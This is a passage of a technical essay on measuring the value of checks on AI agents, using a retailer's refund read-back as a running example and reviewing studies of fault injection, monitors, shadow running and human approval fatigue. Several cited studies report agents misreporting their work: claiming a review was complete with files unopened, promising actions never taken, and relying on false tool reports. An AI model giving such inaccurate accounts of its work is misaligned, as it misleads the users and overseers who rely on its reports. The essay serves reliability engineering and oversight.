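|---|---|---|---|
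| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 124 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 29 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 29 |

Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but Kimi-K2-Thinking succeeded more often without a violation. A developer who found GPT-5 too slow and chose between these two by success rate would therefore pick the agent with more hidden problems, even though neither had been tuned to hide them.

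Most of these problems, however, were not skipped checks. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. Misstatements of the airline's policy or the customer's data accounted for 35% of the violations by GPT-5, 65% by Kimi-K2-Thinking and 55% by Mistral-Large-3. Actions that broke the policy accounted for between 24% and 35%. This category would include missing confirmations, but it also covers actions that the policy forbids outright.

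Even so, the misstatements matter for valuing checks, because a check might catch an invented price or a miscalculated refund. GPT-5 also repeatedly promised to act after the customer had agreed, but never called the tool. A read-back would have shown that nothing had changed. The audit is thus partly a record of faults that occurred in a test where the tools worked.

### Redundant on clean tasks, mostly untested on faults

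Taken at face value, the studies of reasoning models make a good case that much re-checking is wasted. Models repeat themselves, most repetition changes nothing, and training can remove a lot of it with little or no loss of average accuracy. A developer whose live work resembles the maths problems in these studies has a sound reason to cut it. Re-checking also uses compute, and Kang and colleagues found that models do more of it on easy problems than on hard ones, which is hard to defend as careful use of effort.

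The same studies give almost no information about how well the checks would catch problems that start outside the model. Their questions were well posed and their inputs were accurate, so the checks could catch only the model's own errors. None of the five studies tested whether a model with shortened reasoning is worse at noticing a corrupted document, an outdated record or a tool that falsely reports success.

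Yu, Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring what re-checking contributes. They added a made-up search result with a wrong answer to each of the 100 Big-Bench Hard questions, and accuracy fell from 73% to 72%. But they ran this test with a single answer per question and no self-criticism, so it shows how the model copes without the check. They also call the disturbance weak. To measure the check's value, they would have needed to test the model with and without self-criticism, both with and without the false result. The value would be how much smaller the drop in accuracy was with self-criticism than without it.

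This gap matters more if the habit of checking less spreads from the training tasks to other work, and there is some sign that it does. *Correct, Concise and Complete* trained only on maths, yet responses also became shorter on science questions, general knowledge, programming and long documents. They shortened by only 8% to 11% in programming, compared with 36% to 50% on MATH-500, and shorter responses do not necessarily contain fewer checks. Still, a developer who trains an agent to stop re-checking its arithmetic should not assume that it will keep checking other work, such as refunds.

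*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) planted errors to measure what agents miss when they skip part of a review. Twelve current models reviewed sets of files, such as a payments service before release. Each set contained between one and four hidden defects and fit in the model's working memory. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In just over half of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed that its review was complete. These agents missed the planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

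The study used planted errors, so Smyth and colleagues could count the defects the agents missed as well as the files they left unopened. A test that scored only the finished report's fluency and cost would have favoured the agents that opened fewer files. However, opening the files is the task itself in a review, so this is not strictly a study of checks. Nor is it an experiment on skipping, because the agents chose what to leave out, and a difficult set of files could have led both to more skipping and to more missed defects.

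Optimisation can also encourage checks. Models trained by Xiang and colleagues spent more than five times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, because extra work on hard problems raised their reward. The retailer's developers could use the same effect. If 1 in 20 of the refunds in training failed silently, the read-back would earn an average reward of 0.045 per refund and incur a penalty of 0.019. The same training would then teach the agent to keep the read-back, whereas at a fault rate of 1 in 2,000 it teaches the agent to drop it.

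## What operating records can and cannot tell about a check

Before the retailer's developers decide whether the read-back is worth running, they need a list of every check on the refund agent and the fault each one guards against. For each check, the log should record how many cases it should have run on, how many it did run on, how many it flagged, and how many flags proved right. The table shows invented figures for one month.

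| Check | Fault it guards against | Should run | Ran | Flagged | Proved right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund read-back | Tool reports success but records no refund | 100,000 | 100,000 | 60 | 45 |
| Currency check | Refund in a different currency from the sale | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | – |
| Duplicate check | Second refund for the same order | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Crash reconciliation | Payment sent but not logged | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

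A dashboard that showed only flags would show zero for both the currency check and the duplicate check, even though the duplicate check never ran. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that screens the actions of AI agents and logs the policy version, response time and final outcome of every interaction. The version matters because a drop in flags may come from a change to the check itself.

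To fill in the last column, the developers need an oracle. For refunds, they could use the card company's settlement file, which arrives days later and lists every refund that went through. If they compare it with the whole month's log, they will also find the 5 failed refunds that the read-back missed. They can then estimate both the fault rate and the detection rate, but only roughly, because there were only 50 faults. The fault rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 1,500, and the detection rate from 79% to 96%. Even at the low end of both, the read-back saves almost six times its running cost, before counting false alarms.

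Without such a file, the developers would have to review refunds by hand, and could expect to find one missed failure in about 20,000 refunds that the read-back had passed.

### When a check never fires

If a check flags nothing, there may have been no faults, the check may have missed them, or it may not have been running. The currency check did run, so the rule of three applies, but only to faults that the check can catch. Their rate, *p* × *d*, is probably below 3 in 100,000. That means there were at most about 3 currency errors that month if the check catches 90% of them, but there could have been 30 if it catches only 10%.

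A confirmation log is ambiguous. If people approve 97% of an agent's requests, they may be reading carefully and finding few mistakes, or they may be clicking yes out of habit.

Some checks never fire because no possible input can trigger them, as Jeon (2026) points out in *Silent Success*. If the retailer sells only in dollars and its payment tool has no currency setting, the currency check can never fire. The developers can establish this without statistics by reading the code, and then delete the check.

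### The release gate that skipped its own checks

The main case in *Silent Success* is a release gate, a set of automated tests that a new software version had to pass. The software's detectors searched stored sensor readings for specified conditions. On the recorded run, the gate ran six of the eight consistency tests and neither of the two tests of whether the detectors stayed silent when they should. It finished in 48 seconds and passed the build.

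The tests started before one of the databases was ready. A setup step detected the problem, logged a warning and continued. Every test that needed the database raised an error, and the gate marked it as unavailable.

The gate then counted violations only among the tests that had produced a result. The first part had no results and therefore no violations, so it passed. The second part failed the build only if its combined result was "false". Six good results were enough to avoid that, and having no results would have been too. Builds kept passing like this for about two weeks. The only outward sign was the short running time, which looked like an improvement.

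After a small repair, the gate works out from the test definitions how many tests it should run and prints that number beside the number it ran. It also has a third verdict, "unable to determine", which fails the build. The next build failed on the same six of eight. Builds passed again only after the developers fixed the underlying gaps and every test ran. Of the 11 regression tests for the new rule, 6 failed on the old code because it had passed a run in which nothing was tested.

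The third verdict catches a test that didn't run, but it can't show that a test that did run would detect a fault. One detector in the same system was triggering by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped triggering, the repaired gate would still have passed the build.

Jeon anonymised the system, so outsiders can't inspect it. The paper's nine cases don't show how common the problem is, because Jeon went looking for them. But the mistake is easy to make. Jeon's own script for keeping confidential terms out of the paper's files had the same defect.

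Even a complete count of runs can include checks that tested nothing. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents eight weeks of silent failures in a personal-assistant system with 827 automated checks. For months, 67 checks passed while executing empty code, because the program that ran them read their code from the wrong field. A log would have shown all 67 as run. The problem was discovered only when a deliberate violation failed to trigger a new check.

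In the same system, a summary counted the checks that failed but left out those that crashed. During another investigation, the operating system denied the diagnostic tools access to a disk, so they returned nothing, and the log recorded this as normal. A useful log therefore distinguishes checks that found no problem from checks that could not be completed.

### Shadow running

When a check blocks an action, some of the evidence about the check is lost, because nobody sees what the action would have led to. In shadow running, the check records what it would have blocked in live traffic but lets the action go ahead. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's gateway for language models where new controls start this way and block nothing until administrators understand their effect.

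Shadow running is good at exposing false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an observer that checks the same assistant's output every day for invented content. On its first live run, the observer flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources repeated for good reason, and it would have raised the same false alarm every day. Wu fixed the problem before the observer could affect anything, and the observer then flagged nothing for 26 days.

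Before reading the shadow data, Wu had set three conditions for letting the observer act. It had to have no recurring false alarms left to fix, add almost no overhead on quiet days, and have either one confirmed catch or a clean record. The observer met them, but an audit on its first day in the new mode found that, contrary to the reports, its verdicts arrived too late to affect the quality scores. Over the next 12 recorded days, it again flagged nothing. Wu had committed in advance to reporting precision, the share of flags that prove right, as undefined rather than 100% if there were no flags.

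I think it was right to fix the rules beforehand, but a check that has never caught anything in live use can still meet the clean-record condition. Someone who wanted to remove the observer could cite the same 38 quiet days. By the rule of three, those days are compatible with a rate as high as one catchable fault every 13 days.

Shadow running can also help with a check that is already in use. The retailer could let the read-back record its findings on 5% of refunds without acting on them. In an average month, about two of the failures it found would go uncorrected, at a cost of about $900. The developers would learn what happens to those refunds when the check doesn't act. If the accounts department fixes half of them the next morning at no real cost, the average loss is $200 instead of $400.

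For an irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's records, this would mean accepting the damage. A confirmation can't run in shadow, because asking the person is the check. *Persona Guardrail* warns that disagreements between a shadow policy and the active one don't give an error rate until someone has established which was right.

### Estimating missed errors from two checks

When there is no oracle, a second check can help developers estimate how many errors the first one misses. Suppose check A finds 20 errors in a month, check B finds 15, and 10 of them are the same. B found 10 of A's 20 errors, so it seems to catch half of all errors. Its 15 finds should then be half of the total:

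20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Check A found 10 of the 15 errors that check B found, which suggests that A detects about 67% of errors. A found 20 errors in total, so at that rate there were about 30. The two checks together found 25 of them, so about 5 escaped both.

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces this method, called capture-recapture, to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark. Webster and Kemp found that the formulas in common use often give totals that are too small. If we treat every possible total as equally likely beforehand, the counts above give an average total of about 33, with a standard deviation of about 6.

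According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the method requires the number of errors found only by the first inspector (10 in the example), only by the second (5), and by both (10). The log must therefore identify each error, and A must not correct errors before B checks the same work. Running A in shadow mode is one way to ensure that.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, meaning B is as likely to find an error A missed as one A found. If both tend to find the same easy errors, the overlap is too large, so the estimated total is too low and both checks look better than they are. Suppose another 30 refunds failed in a way neither check could detect, because both read the same outdated copy of the payment record. The estimate would still be 30 when the true total was 60, and A's true detection rate would be 33%, not the estimated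 67%. If the checks tend to find different errors, the estimated total is too high and both look worse than they are.

Two language models are a poor choice for A and B. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared a specialised grading model, Jev, with three general language models. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second grading model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so using better models may not prevent shared errors.

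These studies tested how models grade work and answer questions, and the overlap may be smaller for operational checks. Still, the retailer would do better to pair a language model that reads the conversation with ordinary code that compares account balances. Even then, two checks are few, as *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that suitable estimates in software inspection require at least four inspectors. I would treat an estimate from two similar checks as a lower bound on the number of errors.

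### How a working check hides its own value

Some checks reduce the number of recorded errors. Developers may repair the payment tool in response to the read-back's flags. Staff who know that someone will compare their entries with the originals may type more carefully. An earlier check may stop errors before they reach a later one. Wu notes that two code audits during the observer's quiet period found hidden faults before those faults could affect the output the observer reads.

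After any of these changes, operating records show little benefit to justify running a check. The number of recorded failures is the same whether the developers have permanently repaired the payment tool or the check itself is keeping errors rare. In the first case, the fault rate really has fallen and the read-back may now be unnecessary, but in the second, the errors will return when the check is removed.

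Sri Lanka's malaria programme shows the danger of treating a low error count as evidence that a check is no longer needed. The country sprayed houses with insecticide and monitored infections, and *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* reports that recorded cases fell from 91,990 in 1953 to 17 in 1963. Only 6 of those 17 people had caught the disease in the country. The authorities then disbanded many spraying teams. Cases began to rise in 1965, and *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* reports more than 500,000 cases in an epidemic in 1967–1968. The authorities had also reduced spraying in 1954 because cases were falling, and had to restore it quickly when malaria rose.

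Besides overconfidence, *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* lists rainfall and reduced funding as causes. It notes that officials stopped spraying partly to keep mosquitoes from becoming resistant to the insecticide. Officials had also cut back monitoring, so the records became less reliable when the country most needed them.

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, explain that without active control, malaria returns to a level set by the local ecology, the mosquitoes and economic conditions. In the terms used here, spraying had lowered cases without changing the underlying fault rate. But *Resurgent and delayed malaria* points out that cases may stay low if a country has greatly reduced transmission or improved access to treatment, and keeps those measures in place. That would be like repairing the payment tool.

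Sometimes a safeguard's successes do appear in the records but aren't identified as successes. The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had hardware circuits that kept the beam off when the software had set the machine up wrongly. At a centre in Chicago, its fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when new students were using it, and then not for months. Leveson and Turner (1993) describe in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* how a physicist there eventually traced the blown fuses to a software bug. By then, the same bug had contributed to two fatal overdoses on the newer Therac-25.

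The manufacturer had relied more on software in the new machine and had not duplicated all the hardware safeguards. Leveson observes in *Medical Devices* that the manufacturer assumed the software was safe because it was reliable. Nobody had recorded the blown fuses as prevented overdoses. Such a record might have shown what the hardware was for.

Records become even less trustworthy when a low error count is the condition for removing a check. In 2019, Boeing was dropping some quality inspections of manufacturing processes it considered "stable", which, according to The Herald, meant that inspectors found few defects. Recorded defects per aircraft had fallen by 20% in a year. But Bend Bulletin's *Boeing overhauls quality controls* reported that several inspectors had told a union meeting that managers pressed them to have defects fixed without recording them. Boeing later said it had kept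 the 900 inspector jobs it had planned to cut and reinstated any checks it had removed, according to The Columbian's *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work*.

### Faults that have not happened yet

Even honest and complete records cover only the faults that have occurred. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents in the assistant system and found that the automated audit could not have fully caught any of them beforehand. In 12 cases, the audit missed the problem because nobody had thought of that kind of failure. After Wu added checks in response, the audit could block a repeat of 13 of the incidents. People reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures.

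The observer that Wu built later had the same limitation. Its fixed rules caught all 6 examples of the known failures they were designed for and none of 4 new ones. These are small numbers from one system, and Wu wrote both the rules and the tests, but they show how far apart the detection rates for known and new failures can be.

In the retailer's log, the read-back detected 90% of the refunds that the payment tool never recorded. Suppose an update makes the tool send some refunds to the wrong customer's card. A read-back that looks only for the order number and the amount would find both and pass all of these refunds. The developers can't learn this from past months of the log, however many they have. They would have to send a test refund to the wrong card and see whether the read-back flags it.

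## Injecting faults to test automatic checks

In fault injection, testers introduce a known error, such as sending a test refund to the wrong card, to see whether the system or its checks catch it. Engineers used this method to assess the dependability of hardware and software decades before language-model agents existed. Netflix later made a practice of causing failures in its live systems, which became known as chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) adapts the idea to agents with software that makes tools time out, refuse requests, or return incomplete or outdated data at a chosen rate.

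Fault injection suits automatic checks because the testers know which runs contain a fault and can count how many of those faults the check catches. Testers can also show dangerous commands to the people who approve an agent's actions, but people are harder to test because they can get tired or guess that they are being tested.

### The procedure

The retailer's developers can test the refund read-back in five steps:

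1. Name the fault that the check is meant to catch.
2. Choose where to introduce the fault, and confirm that it took effect in each run.
3. Run identical tasks with and without the check, both clean and faulted.
4. Score every run with an oracle that neither the agent nor the check can influence.
5. Report the losses prevented, the cases left unresolved and the running cost.

Whether a fault-injection test shows a check's value can depend on which faults are injected. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tested an agent controller on 100 synthetic tasks, with and without a step that verifies outputs. When tools failed in ways the controller could detect, such as timeouts, it completed 99.3% of tasks either way, and the verifier added one call per task to an average of 2.3. When tools returned plausible wrong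 answers, the controller passed on a wrong result in 17.6% of cases without the verifier and in none with it. A team that injected only detectable faults would therefore have had good evidence for removing the verifier. The tools were simulated and the faults came from a fixed set of templates, so a verifier in live use would probably miss some errors.

To test the read-back, the developers can reproduce a silent failure by having the test payment system send its usual success message without storing the refund. An injected error message would not test the read-back, because the agent could notice the problem from the message itself.

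Testers also have to decide whether an injected fault persists when the agent retries. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, compared their checking system, SilentGuard, with simply sending every tool call twice and using the second reply. When faults affected only the first call, agents completed 60.4% of tasks with the double call and 47.6% with SilentGuard. When the fault persisted, the double call left 74.4% of answers wrong, about the same as no protection. It also repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run, so it would be a poor choice for refunds.

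An injected fault may never take effect. Kraishan attached some faults to a tool that the agent was expected to use, but two of the fault types took effect in only 71% and 74% of their trials. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that the fault never occurred in 118 of 2,100 runs because the agent didn't make the call it targeted. In another 84 runs, a fault that should have truncated the data changed nothing, for instance because there was only one row to return. Such runs are clean runs. If the read-back catches 90% of the faults that take effect, but only 71% of the injected faults do, counting every injected fault puts its detection rate at 64%.

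Once the fault works, the developers can save 250 test refunds just before the payment tool replies, then continue each one in four ways. The table shows invented results.

| | Clean, no read-back | Clean, read-back | Faulted, no read-back | Faulted, read-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund made | 250 | 250 | 0 | 205 |
| Case passed to a person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Customer wrongly told of a refund | 0 | 0 | 250 | 25 |
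| Cost of the check per refund | $0 | $0.02 | $0 | $0.05 |

The clean columns reproduce the ordinary test, in which the read-back adds overhead without any benefit. In the faulted columns, the read-back catches 225 of 250 silent failures (90%).

The clean runs contain no false alarms, but by the rule of three the false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 cases a month. The retailer's operating log gives a much better estimate, because it covers 100,000 refunds and contains 15 false alarms. Fault injection is a good way to measure how often a check catches errors, but false alarms are easier to measure in ordinary traffic.

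Developers who can't save runs in this way can use a tool such as *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026). It records every tool response in a clean run, then repeats the run with one response changed. After the developers add a fix, it injects the same fault again. Calls that match the recording get the recorded response. But once the agent departs from the original run, its new calls go to the live tools, so tools that can delete data or move money should run in a sandbox.

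Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. The agents did worst on the 40 scenarios where the data was wrong but no error appeared, and even the best agent passed only 29 of them. Adding automatic retries to the weakest agent raised its passes on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10, but its passes on outdated data fell from 4 to 3. Injecting a fault therefore confirms a fix only for that fault.

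The scoring program judges the refund test by reading the test payment system's database directly. A language model that reads transcripts is a weaker substitute. Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort 216 runs by type of behaviour, such as endless retrying or fabrication, and the models agreed on 67% of them. When the models instead compared each final answer with the known correct one, they agreed on 94%.

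The test report should count unresolved cases separately, because some checks prevent errors mainly by making the agent decline to answer. On the faults it was designed for, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7%, but correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. In nearly all the remaining runs, the agent said it could not determine the answer. The value of such a check depends on what happens to the unresolved cases. If staff can settle each of the retailer's 20 unresolved refunds for $10, the total cost is $200, compared with $90,000 of losses prevented in the 225 cases that the read-back caught.

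Running a check can also take substantial compute. Kaynar and colleagues added a second model to monitor the agent, which cut fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of faulted runs and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. Its step-by-step supervision took an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps.

### A crash test of agent safeguards

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected faults into the software that carries out an agent's actions. A crash or a lost reply can leave it unclear whether an action took place. An action is idempotent if repeating the request has no further effect. Developers often achieve this by giving each action a fixed identifier, which the receiving system can use to detect repeats.

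Xu compared four versions of the software:

- The simplest carried out every action, even without valid authorisation.
- The authorisation-only version refused unauthorised actions.
- The logging version also kept a permanent record of authorisations.
- The full version also kept a ledger of actions, used identifiers that the receiving system recognised, and saved tamper-evident records. After a crash, it used reconciliation to find out from the receiving system what had happened.

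To keep the inputs identical, Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 invented cases and replayed them through every version. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The oracle was a record of what the receiving system had done, kept separate from the ledger. The table shows the counts, which were the same on both platforms, and the speed on Linux.

| Condition | What Xu measured | Simplest version | Full version |
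|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Successful actions | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| No fault | Actions per second | 319 | 42 |
| Invalid authorisation | Unauthorised actions carried out | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Crash or replayed request | Actions repeated | 117 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

All four versions succeeded on every clean run, and the full version ran at about a seventh of the simplest version's speed. A developer with only those results would choose the simplest. The slowdown may matter less than it seems, because the median delay on Windows rose by only about 91 milliseconds, which might be negligible for an agent that waits several seconds for a language model. At the slow end, though, the difference exceeded a second.

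The count of 117 repeats does not measure loss, because the harm from a repeat depends on the kind of action. In a follow-up test with lost or delayed replies, the three simpler versions repeated every new alert and every ticket update. They never repeated a change of case status, because the receiving system rejected the second attempt. Writing the same update to a ticket twice may also leave it with the right contents. To value the safeguard, a developer would have to estimate the loss from repeating each kind of action, which may be close to zero for some kinds.

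Xu's original test could not confirm that the lost and delayed replies had occurred, so Xu excluded those trials from the counts as unknown. Xu then ran new trials in which the fault-injection software logged a receipt for each fault.

The trials also show why developers should test safeguards separately. When Xu removed only reconciliation from the full version, the software still repeated no actions. But after all 100 crashes that came just after an action, it could not determine whether the action had taken place. The full version resolved all 100 cases. A test that counted only repeats would have shown no benefit from reconciliation.

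By contrast, the version with only an authorisation check blocked all 100 attempts at unauthorised actions, with no measurable slowdown compared with the simplest version. The logging version ran at about half that speed and produced the same counts as the authorisation-only version in every comparison with the full version. The log added no protection against these faults, though a company might still need it for audits.

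The full version could also fail in a new way. It did not mark an action complete without saved evidence, so when Xu made the evidence store fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The software tried to save evidence only after sending the action, so an unresolved action could already have taken effect. Whether stopping is better than continuing without evidence depends on the action, and Xu recommends that developers make that choice explicitly.

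Xu built the software, the receiving system and the oracle, and the thousands of trials reuse the same 24 cases, so the evidence is weaker than it appears from the number of trials. In the follow-up test, the full version did better than the simplest version on 8 of 12 cases and tied on the other 4.

### Reading the record in time

In Xu's study, the software ran the checks automatically. An agent that decides for itself whether to read a record back may do so too late or not at all. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this by injecting faults into the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. It tested each model only on tasks the model had first solved without a fault, so that failures would be unlikely to come from the task itself. This also excluded the tasks that each model found hardest.

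In one kind of fault, the airline's tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. Reading the reservation back would reveal the error. The table shows when each model read the unchanged record, relative to when it first used the tool's false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed.

| Model | Runs | Before | After | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
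| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Every model had solved these tasks when the tool worked, so clean runs alone would not have shown the difference between 29 of 29 and 0 of 30.

Across the five models, the agents relied on the false report in 101 of the 141 runs. These include all 84 runs in which the agent saw the record too late or not at all. In the other 57 runs, the agent saw the record in time, and it avoided the mistake in 40 of them.

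GPT-5.6 Terra read the record in 22 of 25 runs, but usually after it had relied on the report, so counting read-backs is not enough. A late read-back can still help, and in 26 of the 27 late cases across all models, the agent no longer stood by the false report at the end. A quick correction may prevent the whole loss if the customer is still in the conversation, but it may come too late if the agent has already cancelled the customer's other flight. The detection rate should therefore count errors caught before the loss occurs, even if the agent has already used the false report.

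Whether an agent reads back can also depend on a few words in the prompt. He and colleagues compared 115 matched pairs of runs with and without a cue to read the reservation again. Without the cue, read-backs fell from 61 to 18, and none of the 18 came in time. Reliance on the false report rose from 76 runs to all 115. An engineer who shortened the prompt could remove most read-backs by accident, and would probably notice only a faster agent in a test where every change went through.

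He and colleagues also tested whether the record itself made the difference by altering the stored reservation to agree with the false report, so that a read-back would find nothing wrong. The agents then relied on the report in all 56 runs, up from 47 of 56. They had avoided some mistakes because of what the record contained, and reading it back did not help by itself.

But an agent may not use the evidence it has. In a different kind of fault, the tool gave a return date that conflicted with the outbound flight in the same response. The models relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs.

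### Flagging a fault and preventing a loss

SilentGuard's main test shows how much detecting a fault can differ from preventing a loss. It checks counts from databases that may silently ignore part of a query. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 liver samples, of which 30 are frozen. A working database returns 30 for frozen liver samples and 90 for liver samples that are not frozen, which add up to 120. A database that ignores the frozen/not-frozen condition returns 120 both times, and the sum of 240 proves that something is wrong.

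Dip and colleagues gave the results of this test to a language-model judge, which flagged 82.4% of faulted runs and 13.9% of clean ones. When the agents received its verdict as advice, they usually reported the flagged number anyway, and wrong answers fell only from 74.0% to 71.2%, a relative reduction of about 4%. When the software withheld any number the judge had flagged, wrong answers fell to 6.1%. SilentGuard, which uses no judge and withholds any number that fails the test, reduced them to 1.7%.

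Those figures are averages over seven open models. A warning worked better on the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, whose wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, they fell only from 62.3% to 53.9%, and for GPT-5.6 Luna they rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. The warning also lowered the three models' average accuracy on clean tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%, a drop that an ordinary test would have shown. With SilentGuard, all three gave wrong answers in at most 1.4% of faulted runs, and their average accuracy on clean tasks was 98.1%.

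This is a reason for the retailer to build the read-back into the payment tool. If the tool returns a success message only after the stored record shows the refund, the detection rate depends much less on which model runs the agent.

### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Software testers often plant small bugs, called mutants, in a program to see how many its tests catch. The result is useful only to the extent that tests which catch mutants also catch programmers' real mistakes. Similarly, a check that catches injected tool faults may not catch the faults that occur in real use.

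Dip and colleagues looked for real examples by sending plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases:

- Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count as if nothing were wrong. The largest of these counts was 691 times too high.
- Six of the 14 they could test silently returned fewer records than the query had asked for.
- Three ignored a filter when its value contained a typing error.

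Of the 15, 11 had at least one of these faults. This supports injecting ignored filters, but there is no such evidence from live services for the other kinds of fault in the main benchmark.

They also tested SilentGuard on six kinds of fault they wrote after freezing its design. Without an agent in the loop, it cut wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%, a much smaller improvement than on the faults it was built for. It never flagged one of the new faults, in which the database matched words too loosely, because the counts still added up. It also withheld 122 answers in this test, 43 of which would have been right.

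When the documentation misnamed one filter, SilentGuard cut wrong answers on nine of the real databases from 89.8% to 21.3%. But nearly all of the benefit came from a much simpler check, which rejects any filter name missing from the database's published list. This check alone left 21.0% of answers wrong. A developer who had relied on the simulated test would have credited the wrong part of the system. The simple check doesn't catch errors where the filter's name is right but its value is in the wrong format.

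An average over several kinds of fault can hide differences in how well a check handles each kind. The monitor built by Kaynar and colleagues cut fabricated answers by more than a third overall, but on truncated data it cut them only from 38.3% to 32.1% of runs. An error triggers the monitor, and truncated data doesn't produce one, so the monitor never acted in 224 of those 324 runs. The overall reduction would have been smaller if more of the injected faults had been truncated data.

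The retailer's developers should therefore report a detection rate for each kind of fault. If the read-back catches 90% of unrecorded refunds and no refunds sent to the wrong card, a test with equal numbers of each gives an overall detection rate of 45%. If 49 out of 50 faults in live use are unrecorded refunds, the overall rate there is about 88%.

The best source of realistic faults is the retailer's own history. If the developers copied only the 45 failed refunds that the read-back caught last month, the measured detection rate would be close to 100%. They should also include, in proportion, the 5 it missed, and ask someone who doesn't know how the read-back works to invent a few more faults.

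### Why a detection rate says nothing about the fault rate

Testers choose how often to inject faults, so the number of faults in a test doesn't show how often they occur in live use. Gupta's software offers three settings, at which about 7.5%, 17.5% or 27.5% of tool calls fail. These settings help compare two agents under the same stress, but even the lowest is 150 times the retailer's rate of silent failures. An agent that struggles at that setting might run for weeks in live use without trouble, while coping well there doesn't mean an agent can do without a check against a rare and costly fault.

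Dip and colleagues show how their results would change with the fault rate. If a quarter of tasks were faulty, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Unprotected agents would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. The choice between the two kinds of agents is much less clear when faults are rare, and the lowest rate Dip and colleagues consider is 10%.

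## Injecting faults to test human confirmation

The refund read-back compares the same records in the same way every time, so a few hundred injected faults give a good estimate of how often it catches a failed refund. But a confirmation depends on a person, and people who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them, which developers call approval fatigue. A confirmation may therefore catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer.

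Suppose the retailer's agent also needs a staff member's approval for every refund above $500. Of the 2,000 such requests staff receive each month, four contain a mistake, such as a wrong amount, and each mistake costs $600 if nobody catches it. Careful reading takes a minute per request, or about 50 cents of staff time. If staff catch 80% of the mistakes, the confirmation prevents $1,920 of loss a month and costs $1,000. If they catch only 14%, the same $1,000 of reading prevents $336 of loss.

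If staff stop reading requests and click "approve" after five seconds, the confirmation costs about $83 a month and still saves more than that, but it lets through most of the $2,400 in losses it was meant to prevent. The problem would be hard to see in the approval log. If staff reject no valid requests, those who catch 80% of the mistakes approve 99.84% of requests, and those who catch 14% approve 99.97%.

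### Rare targets are easy to miss

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mostly through visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects and report whether it is there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found it with driving hazards, baggage images and mammograms.

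At the lowest rate, each volunteer had to search 2,000 pictures to see 20 tools. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that nobody can ask radiologists to read thousands of scans for one experiment. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) instead added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half of the cases were cancers. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since the readers knew that every case in the session was part of a study.

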